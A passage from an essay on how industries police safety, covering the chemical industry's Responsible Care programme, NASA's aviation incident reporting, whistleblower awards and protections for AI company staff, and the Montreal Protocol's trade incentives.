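The startups now designing small reactors have no such history, and they compete with each other for investors and customers. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hopes to join, but an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee its reactors. INPO has had more success outside the pilot. Its supplier programme includes 11 reactor vendors, and INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

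Place warns the newcomers that an accident at one company would endanger the whole industry. That is as true now as it was in 1979, but a startup that will run out of money unless it builds quickly has less to lose from a distant disaster than a utility with ten working reactors. Insurers may have more influence, because they use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. But many of the startups are years away from having a working reactor to insure.

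## Chemicals: a voluntary safety programme without penalties

The American chemical industry also set up a safety programme after a disaster, but the programme at first had no outside inspectors and, in practice, no penalties. On December 3, 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

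The companies therefore depended on one another, at least for their reputations. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, quote a Dow vice-president who realized that a company could have "the best performance in the world" and still suffer from somebody else's accident. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

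Canadian chemical producers introduced a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. By 2000 the industry had adopted versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, took it up in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership.

### What members promised

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and emergency planning with the local community. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or using less paper in its offices.

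Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association said it would revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

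The programme also required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a consumer group tested this in 1992 by phoning 192 members' plants with nine questions. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association added a voluntary review by industry peers, but when the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the required information.

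### Dirtier firms joined

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using emissions data that federal law requires plants to report. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount. Firms that were dirty for their branch were more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier branches.

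The costs and benefits of joining help explain this. Suppose membership costs a firm $3 million a year in dues and staff time, but saves a dirty firm $5 million a year because it can point to the programme when neighbours sue or reporters call. A clean firm has fewer accusations to answer, so membership saves it only $2 million. Only the dirty firm joins. Economists call it adverse selection when an arrangement attracts the members who do it the most harm.

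Suppose the association expels members that don't clean up. Membership is worth a net $2 million a year to the dirty firm, so it will clean up if that costs less than $2 million a year and leave if it costs more. If the association never expels a member, the firm can keep the $2 million a year and change nothing.

Real firms had other reasons to join. Large firms, firms that specialized in chemicals and firms with well-known names were also more likely to be members, probably because the industry's bad reputation hurt them most. Some dirty firms may have joined to learn how to improve. King and Lenox concede that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

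### Members improved more slowly

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other firms in their branch. The gap was about 6 percent of a standard deviation a year, after allowing for how dirty each firm was initially. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the estimate kept the same sign but was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

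King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Before 1990, future members and other firms were cutting their emissions at similar rates. Afterwards, non-members sped up their cuts by about 11 percentage points a year and members by only about 2, possibly because critics turned their attention to firms outside the programme. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions without having improved any faster than other firms.

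Selection could also explain members' slower progress, if firms joined because they found it hard to reduce pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used the characteristics of a firm's other plants. If pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution.

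They concluded that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, the increase was 7 to 9 percent in some versions of the analysis and absent in others, but no version showed that the average member's plant had become cleaner.

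### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a drop of 69 percent. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their conference slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show where the estimate comes from:

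| Plants | Serious accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 |
| Members, predicted by the model | 1.32 |
| The same members without the programme, predicted by the model | 4.31 |

Members' plants had more accidents than other plants. The programme looks effective only because the model predicts that, without it, members' plants would have been almost four times as dangerous as non-members' plants were. Members did tend to run more hazardous operations, but that is a big difference to assume. The result in the slides was only weakly significant, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

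When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. That would be a drop in accidents of roughly 30 percent, which they valued at $180 million a year. This estimate is easier to believe, though matching can't correct for unrecorded differences between the plants.

The programme could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Preventing an accident saves a company money on insurance and lawsuits, and sometimes only requires managers to pay more attention. The programme encouraged this by making chief executives sign the annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Workers also want to avoid explosions. Reducing pollution, however, usually requires expensive equipment, and if the law allows the pollution, the company may get nothing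 back.

Any effect on accidents seems to have faded. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. The programme may have helped only in its early years, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

### The auditors arrive

By 2002 American law covered 75 percent of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 percent in 1988. The association announced a new management system that year and later required every member to hire independent auditors. Certification began in 2005. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and repeat them every three years.

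*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions among 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

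These studies could have missed a modest improvement. Serious accidents are rare, and Li and colleagues' 2014 draft covered only 150. Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft found some signs that members' emissions were falling faster by 2009 and 2010, so certification may have taken a few years to work. The 2014 draft also left out firms that quit the association between 2001 and 2005, so it can't show whether the prospect of an audit drove bad performers away.

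The more likely explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. They certify that a company has a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but they don't set a limit on its emissions, so a company with modest goals can pass.

### What the programme bought

If the programme didn't make plants cleaner, companies must have had some other reason to keep it going. Barnett and King looked for one in share prices. They measured how the shares of other chemical firms moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed somebody between 1980 and 2000.

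Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same branch about 0.3 percent of their share price. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of the programme, and was negligible once the programme existed. Barnett and King looked for signs that investors were simply forgetting Bhopal and found none. The smaller losses followed accidents at member firms, which fits their explanation that plant tours, advertising and quick information after an accident had reassured people.

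This reassurance may have been partly deserved. Investors may have overreacted to small accidents after Bhopal, and a city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he was less afraid because he now knew how much testing went on there. But share prices reflect investors' expectations about profits, including the risk of new regulation, and don't measure whether a plant has become safer for its neighbours.

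Members' shares were no better protected than those of other firms. Free riders also benefited from the calmer stock market, so that benefit doesn't explain why a selfish firm would pay to join. A very large company might pay anyway, because so much of the benefit goes to its own shareholders. Chemical companies are also one another's best customers, so the big ones can press their suppliers to take part, although Barnett and King found only anecdotal evidence of such pressure.

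Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found a benefit that went only to members. Federal safety inspectors made fewer planned visits (those not triggered by an accident or complaint) to members' plants, and may have been more lenient when they came. Visiting safer plants less often would make sense, but the evidence that members' plants were safer is limited. A programme that reduces scrutiny of its members without improving their conduct could leave the public worse off than no programme.

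### The industry's reply

The association has mostly answered its critics by pointing to reforms and results. In 2002, when reporters asked about King and Lenox's findings, its spokesman said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King was also hopeful about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited his research with helping the programme achieve its promise. The later studies of certification don't support this optimism.

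The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports that members have had 24 percent fewer of the most serious class of leaks, fires and similar events since 2017, and that their employees' injury rate has fallen by 26 percent. Contractors' injury rate fell by only 11 percent. The council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017.

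If the figures are right, these are real improvements. No independent study covers the years since 2010, so the programme may work better now than it did. But the council doesn't show what happened at similar plants outside the programme. In the 1990s members' emissions also fell, but more slowly than non-members'.

3E, a company that sells compliance services, wrote in a trade article that council members are three times safer than other chemical companies. But this could be a selection effect, since large companies can afford more safety staff and are more likely to be members.

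### Telling the difference

A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care in the 1990s risked little more than embarrassment at a regional meeting, whereas a nuclear company that defied INPO could face trouble with its insurer and the federal regulator. The risk of embarrassment may have been enough to make chemical executives pay attention to accidents, which were costing them money anyway, but it evidently wasn't enough to make them buy pollution controls.

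King and Lenox suggested that "informed outsiders" may have to impose the penalties, because an association has both legal and selfish reasons to be lenient with its members. The audits introduced in 2005 brought in outsiders, but gave them information mainly about procedures. Companies would face a much harsher test if auditors measured emissions and a company lost its membership after a bad report.

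Outsiders also need data to tell whether a programme is working. King and Lenox could judge this one only because federal law made every sizeable plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner was a member. The association refused to tell Li and colleagues which companies had belonged to it between 2002 and 2004, despite repeated requests.

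## Aviation reports and whistleblower awards: rewarding people who disclose danger

Inspectors and auditors depend on what employees are willing to tell them, and employees often suffer for speaking up. Roger Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him after he gave evidence about *Challenger*, and some doctors kept quiet about an incompetent colleague for fear of retribution. A warning that prevents a crash benefits passengers who never hear about it, while the person who gave it may lose their job. People who report their own mistakes may also be admitting to a violation.

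American law has tried to change this in two ways. Pilots who report their own mistakes can escape a penalty, and people who expose fraud can get a share of the money the government recovers.

### A near miss that only one airline heard about

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control instruction while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots but had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

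The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. It soon recognized that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA does aviation research but has no power over pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA paid most of the cost.

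Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude has ten days from the violation, or from when they should have noticed it, to send NASA a written report. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form containing the pilot's name and contact details, returns it to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes anything from the report that could identify the people involved.

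If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. But a pilot who shows the receipt won't be fined or suspended, provided the violation was unintentional and the FAA hasn't found another one in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incidents that show a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

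Filing a report is much like free insurance for the pilot. Suppose a suspension would cost $20,000 in lost pay, and there is a 5 percent chance that the FAA will hear about the mistake from somebody else. The receipt is worth $1,000 on average, and filing takes perhaps half an hour. Filing doesn't make a penalty more likely, because the FAA never learns who sent the report. So even a pilot who cares nothing for other people's safety has a reason to file. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an association of pilots and aircraft owners, says that pilots often file to get the waiver.

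The incentive to report is weaker for a mistake that nobody else is likely to have noticed, and absent when a pilot sees a hazard but hasn't broken any rule. The system therefore still depends partly on goodwill.

### Two million reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports.

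Many of the hazards are mundane. In 2023, for example, NASA alerted the FAA that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting for clearance, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy, told the controllers and promised corrected charts by October. An inspector checking whether pilots followed the rules could easily have missed this, because a pilot could follow one chart and still surprise a controller who was using the other.

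It is much harder to tell how many accidents the system has prevented. Before 2025, American airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, but aircraft, training and collision warnings had also improved since the 1970s. Anyone in American aviation can file a report, so there is no comparable group without the system. On the system's fortieth anniversary, NASA described it as one of 185 sources of information that the FAA and the industry use to monitor risk. It has clearly led to repairs, and at least one of them has very likely prevented an accident, but the system's share of the overall improvement is unknown.

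The number of reports isn't a good measure of danger either. NASA warns that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample of what happens in the air. A rise in reports may mean flying has become more dangerous, or just that more people have learned about the waiver.

### The warnings before the Potomac collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) counts 33 reports in NASA's system from 1988 to 2024 in which pilots described close calls between airplanes and helicopters there. In one from April 2024, a pilot described passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from controllers, and suggested keeping airplanes and helicopters further apart.

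That was less than one report a year, and radar data showed far more encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Pilots may have had each other in sight in many of these cases, so not all were close calls. But in 85 cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

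The FAA had access to the reports and the radar data but missed the risk. After a near collision in 2013, a group that included controllers from the airport's tower proposed moving or removing the helicopter route near the runway. Their managers didn't adopt the idea, and members recalled getting little explanation. FAA reviewers mostly examined incidents one at a time and asked whether anybody had broken a rule. In November 2026, the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* likewise concluded that the FAA hadn't consistently used the safety information it had, and that some of the hazards remained.

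NASA couldn't make the FAA act. Connell writes in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the system "does not monitor or demand corrective action", because reporters might stop trusting it if it seemed to take sides. This neutrality encourages people to report, but it also means NASA depends on others to use the reports.

Some air traffic staff were also afraid to speak up. A few would talk to investigators only because they had retired or soon would. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an investigator told the board that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The FAA's promise not to punish staff who filed reports evidently still left managers with ways to make life difficult for them.

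The Army had the opposite problem. The brigade's pilots hadn't filed a single formal hazard report in the year before the crash, although NTSB investigators found that Army helicopter crews felt comfortable raising safety concerns. The pilots didn't explain why. Research on other pilots suggests that some don't report because it takes effort and they doubt anything will change, and protection from punishment does little to address those reasons.

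### A share of the money

People who file aviation safety reports with NASA mostly avoid a penalty for something they did themselves. Some American laws offer cash to employees who expose an employer's misconduct, because these employees often have no penalty to avoid and much more to lose.

The oldest important whistleblower award law is the False Claims Act of 1863, which Congress passed after contractors cheated the Union army. It lets a private person who knows of fraud against the federal government sue on the government's behalf. The defendant may have to pay three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The person who sued usually gets 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't.

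The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has run a similar programme since Congress authorized it in 2010. People who volunteer original information about a breach of securities law can get 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, if the penalties exceed $1 million. They don't have to bring a lawsuit, and they can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer.

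One of the best-known False Claims Act cases concerned a dangerous product, Pfizer's painkiller Bextra. John Kopchinski, a Pfizer sales representative, objected to the company's marketing of the drug for uses and doses that regulators had refused to approve on safety grounds. He sued in 2003, the year Pfizer fired him. In 2009 the company agreed to pay $2.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over Bextra and other drugs. The federal government's share of the civil settlement was about $669 million. Six whistleblowers received $102 million of that share, or roughly 15 percent, and Kopchinski got about half of the $102 million. During the six years he waited, his salary fell from $125,000 to about $40,000.

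Congress has also applied the idea to safety. Under a 2015 law, people in the car industry who report serious defects can get 10 to 30 percent of penalties over $1 million. The first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who told American regulators in 2016 that the company was handling engine defects improperly. Hyundai later fired him. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia paid $81 million in penalties, and in 2021 Kim received the maximum share, more than $24 million.

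These are the successes, but most people who send a tip get nothing. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It awarded $255 million to 47 people, an average of $5.4 million each. Excluding the tips from those two people, that is about one award for every 230 tips, although the awards were for tips from earlier years. At those odds, a tip is worth about $23,000 on average. An employee with good documents has far better odds, but someone who expects to lose $1 million in future earnings by reporting would need about a one-in-five chance of an average award to break even.

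### Do awards work?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them and the SEC only 7 percent. False Claims Act awards are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent in others. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the awards may not explain the whole difference.

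The same study shows why employees might want to be paid. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee reported being fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. Few people would go through that for esteem, and Dyck and colleagues found little sign that employees gained much of it.

Later research also suggests that awards deter fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies that became exposed to whistleblower awards when the SEC programme began with companies that were already exposed through state laws. They estimated that the programme reduced accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12 to 22 percent. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, since both groups went through the same recovery from the financial crisis. In a study of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older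 people, Jetson Leder-Luis estimated that whistleblower suits which recovered $1.9 billion deterred about ten times that amount in improper spending.

Critics worry that the prospect of millions of dollars will encourage false accusations. Britain's financial regulators rejected awards in 2014 partly for this reason, and said there was no evidence that awards improved the number or quality of disclosures. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) later tested this by comparing American appeals courts, some of which interpret the False Claims Act more generously to whistleblowers. Where the financial incentives were stronger, people filed more suits, and a larger share of them ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, that share should have fallen. Someone still has to read all the tips, though, and the two people who wrote to the SEC so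 often show how easy it is to send bad ones.

Payment could also crowd out the sense of duty that leads some people to report without pay. The legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked about 2,000 employees how they would react to fraud by their employer under different laws. Among people who found the fraud deeply offensive, a small reward could be less effective than a legal duty to report, much as the small fine in Haifa backfired. Large rewards had more effect on people who weren't especially offended. In a laboratory experiment, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2020) found that rewards increased whistleblowing without much weakening people's concern for what others would think of them. The existing programmes seem to avoid the problem with small rewards because their minimums are high.

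All these awards are shares of a penalty, which is a bigger problem for safety. If an engineer's warning persuades a company to fix a dangerous product before the company breaks any law, there is no penalty and so no award. Waiting until the violation is larger can increase the payment. However, an employee who waits may lose the award to a colleague who reports first, and the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

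### What an employee of an AI company can count on

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI companies, meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a breach of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and needs reasonable grounds to believe the report is true, but not proof.

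An employee who sues has to show that the disclosure contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These updates at least address the Army pilots' problem, since people who hear what happened to their report have more reason to send another.

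The law leaves out many people who might notice a danger. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so contractors don't qualify and an engineer on a product team may not. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only if they reasonably believe somebody has broken a law or regulation, and a company can take great risks with AI without breaking either. New York's general law also protects former employees and contractors, and it covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

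U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect AI workers who report serious dangers, even if the danger isn't illegal. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double the pay they had lost, and employers couldn't make them sign these rights away.

None of these measures pays anybody for a warning about AI risk. An employee could get an award only if the danger also involved something an existing programme covers, which in practice mostly means fraud. If a company lied to investors about its safety testing and the SEC collected $100 million, the employee who reported it could receive between $10 million and $30 million. The False Claims Act might apply if the company had lied to a government customer. But an employee who reports a company for openly taking an enormous risk can't expect an award, because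 the company hasn't defrauded anyone.

The fraud laws also reward employees for reporting to the right body. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the retaliation protections in the law that created the SEC programme cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells a manager first, as most companies would prefer, may have to rely on weaker protections.

### Confidentiality and equity

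In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the agreements. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them.

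The law now stops companies from enforcing such terms against some people. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, and an SEC rule forbids agreements that obstruct reports to the commission. Federal law also lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher who tells the public about a legal but dangerous project can still be sued for breach of confidentiality. Resigning in protest, as some AI staff did in 2026, doesn't end a duty to keep secrets.

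Equity can keep people quiet even without an agreement. Suppose an employee has $4 million in company stock, half of it not yet vested. Being fired would cost the employee the unvested $2 million as well as their salary. Even if the company doesn't retaliate, a public warning that reduces its value by 10 percent would cost the employee $400,000. Every colleague would lose money too, and the employee could expect some of them to resent it.

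Employees could remove much of this conflict by selling their stock, but they can't sell shares that haven't vested. Staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company allows it, which gives the company another way to reward loyalty. Equity gives staff a selfish reason to warn their managers, since a disaster could make their shares worthless, but much less reason to warn anyone outside the company.

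## The Montreal Protocol: making it costly for states and firms to stay outside

A government can fine a company or protect a whistleblower, but nobody has that kind of authority over governments. A state can refuse to sign a treaty and can usually leave one it has signed. Even so, every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

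The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone there shields people from ultraviolet light, so losing it leads to more skin cancer and cataracts.

Some CFCs stay in the air for a century and spread around the planet. A country that gives them up pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone, including countries that keep using them. It may also lose business to those countries. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but European governments did not. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market as a result.

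### Worth doing alone

This looks like a standard free-rider problem, but for the United States it wasn't one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduces what the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected in the late 1980s, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Everyone follows the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
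| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer, which the EPA thought would otherwise kill more than five million Americans by 2165. Such long-range estimates depend heavily on how much weight they give to future lives, and the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if it had overstated the benefits tenfold, the benefits of acting alone would still have been six times the costs.

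The last row shows why the United States wanted a treaty anyway. Without one, growing CFC use elsewhere would have destroyed half the ozone layer by 2100 whatever Americans did. Other governments had less reason to act. Britain earned a lot from exporting CFCs, and the European Community proposed only a freeze. India and China wanted refrigerators and pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of the CFCs. Sunstein adds that skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, so many poorer countries expected to gain less.

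### What the treaty changed

The original text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by half from 1998. These limits bound no one until at least eleven states or regional bodies that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified. A country could therefore ratify early without the risk of cutting its own use while all the big consumers stayed out.

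Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later to stop importing products that contained them. From 1993, any CFCs a member exported to a non-member counted against the exporter's own limit. The only exception was for non-members that could prove they were meeting the treaty's limits, so countries were penalized for using CFCs freely rather than just for declining to sign.

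Developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer countries' compliance costs. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*).

### The tipping point

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, thinks the trade ban was a major reason countries joined, because it changed what each one gained by staying out. Suppose, for example, that twenty identical countries are deciding whether to give up CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 10 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included. Now suppose members also stop trading with non-members in anything that involves CFCs, and each broken trading link costs each side 1.

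| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0 | −28 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | −8 | 0 |
| 14 | 5 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 6 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 19 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 0 |

Without the ban, a country is always 9 better off staying out, so nobody joins, although all twenty would gain 10 if everyone did. The ban turns this prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point. Once fifteen countries have joined, it is in each remaining country's own interest to join too, but with fewer the treaty falls apart. Barrett (2022) stresses that moving early is risky in such a game, since a country that switches when few others do loses heavily.

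An entry threshold removes that risk. If the treaty takes effect only when sixteen countries have ratified it, each of the sixteen gains 2 instead of losing, and the remaining four then gain by joining. The fund lowers the tipping point, because a country gains by joining once ten others have if somebody else pays its cost of 10. The others can afford to pay it because each new member brings them benefits worth 19 in total.

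A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may not believe the threat. Barrett argues that they believed this one because without it production would have moved to non-members, undoing the members' cuts and taking their business. He says the members never had to impose the ban. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how India, which had planned to expand its CFC industry, joined in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and the fund offered to pay.

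### DuPont changes sides

Companies, not states, made CFCs, and the largest producer, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world's capacity. In the 1970s it fought regulation but promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat. It identified possible substitutes, then stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s, when the scientific case against CFCs seemed to weaken and new rules looked unlikely. The substitutes cost more, and customers wouldn't buy them while CFCs were available.

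In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits. CFCs were a poor business by then, because the market for spray cans had collapsed and left American producers with too many factories. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much, and that only a few big companies had the skill to make them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Customers could bear the higher price, since the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But the cheaper CFCs had to be taken off the market, and only governments could do that.

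DuPont's main CFC patents had lapsed decades before it changed its mind, because the basic chemicals date from the 1920s and American patents then lasted 17 years. This supports DuPont's officials, who denied the popular story that the company changed its mind because its patents were running out. The know-how behind the substitutes mattered instead, and DuPont did well there. When developing countries asked for compulsory licences to make the substitutes, the other governments refused.

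DuPont itself attributes its decision to abandon CFCs to science. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, still maintained in a letter to senators, quoted in Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, that the evidence didn't "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, a scientific panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

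That may well be true, but DuPont's management had already decided in 1986 that the company's future lay in substitutes, so there was less to discuss. The panel's report also made tighter regulation almost certain, so the timing fits commercial calculation as well as conscience. DuPont most likely acted when it did because of the science, and resisted so little because it saw the prospect of a better business in substitutes.

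There is also a dispute about whether industry support led to the treaty or resulted from it. Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the EPA, told Inside Climate News that companies opposed the deal right up to the signing and disclosed almost nothing about alternatives. Once governments had signed, the companies found they had far more alternatives to offer than they had thought. This account is compatible with DuPont's shift, because DuPont wanted only a cap on production in 1986, while the treaty cut production by half.

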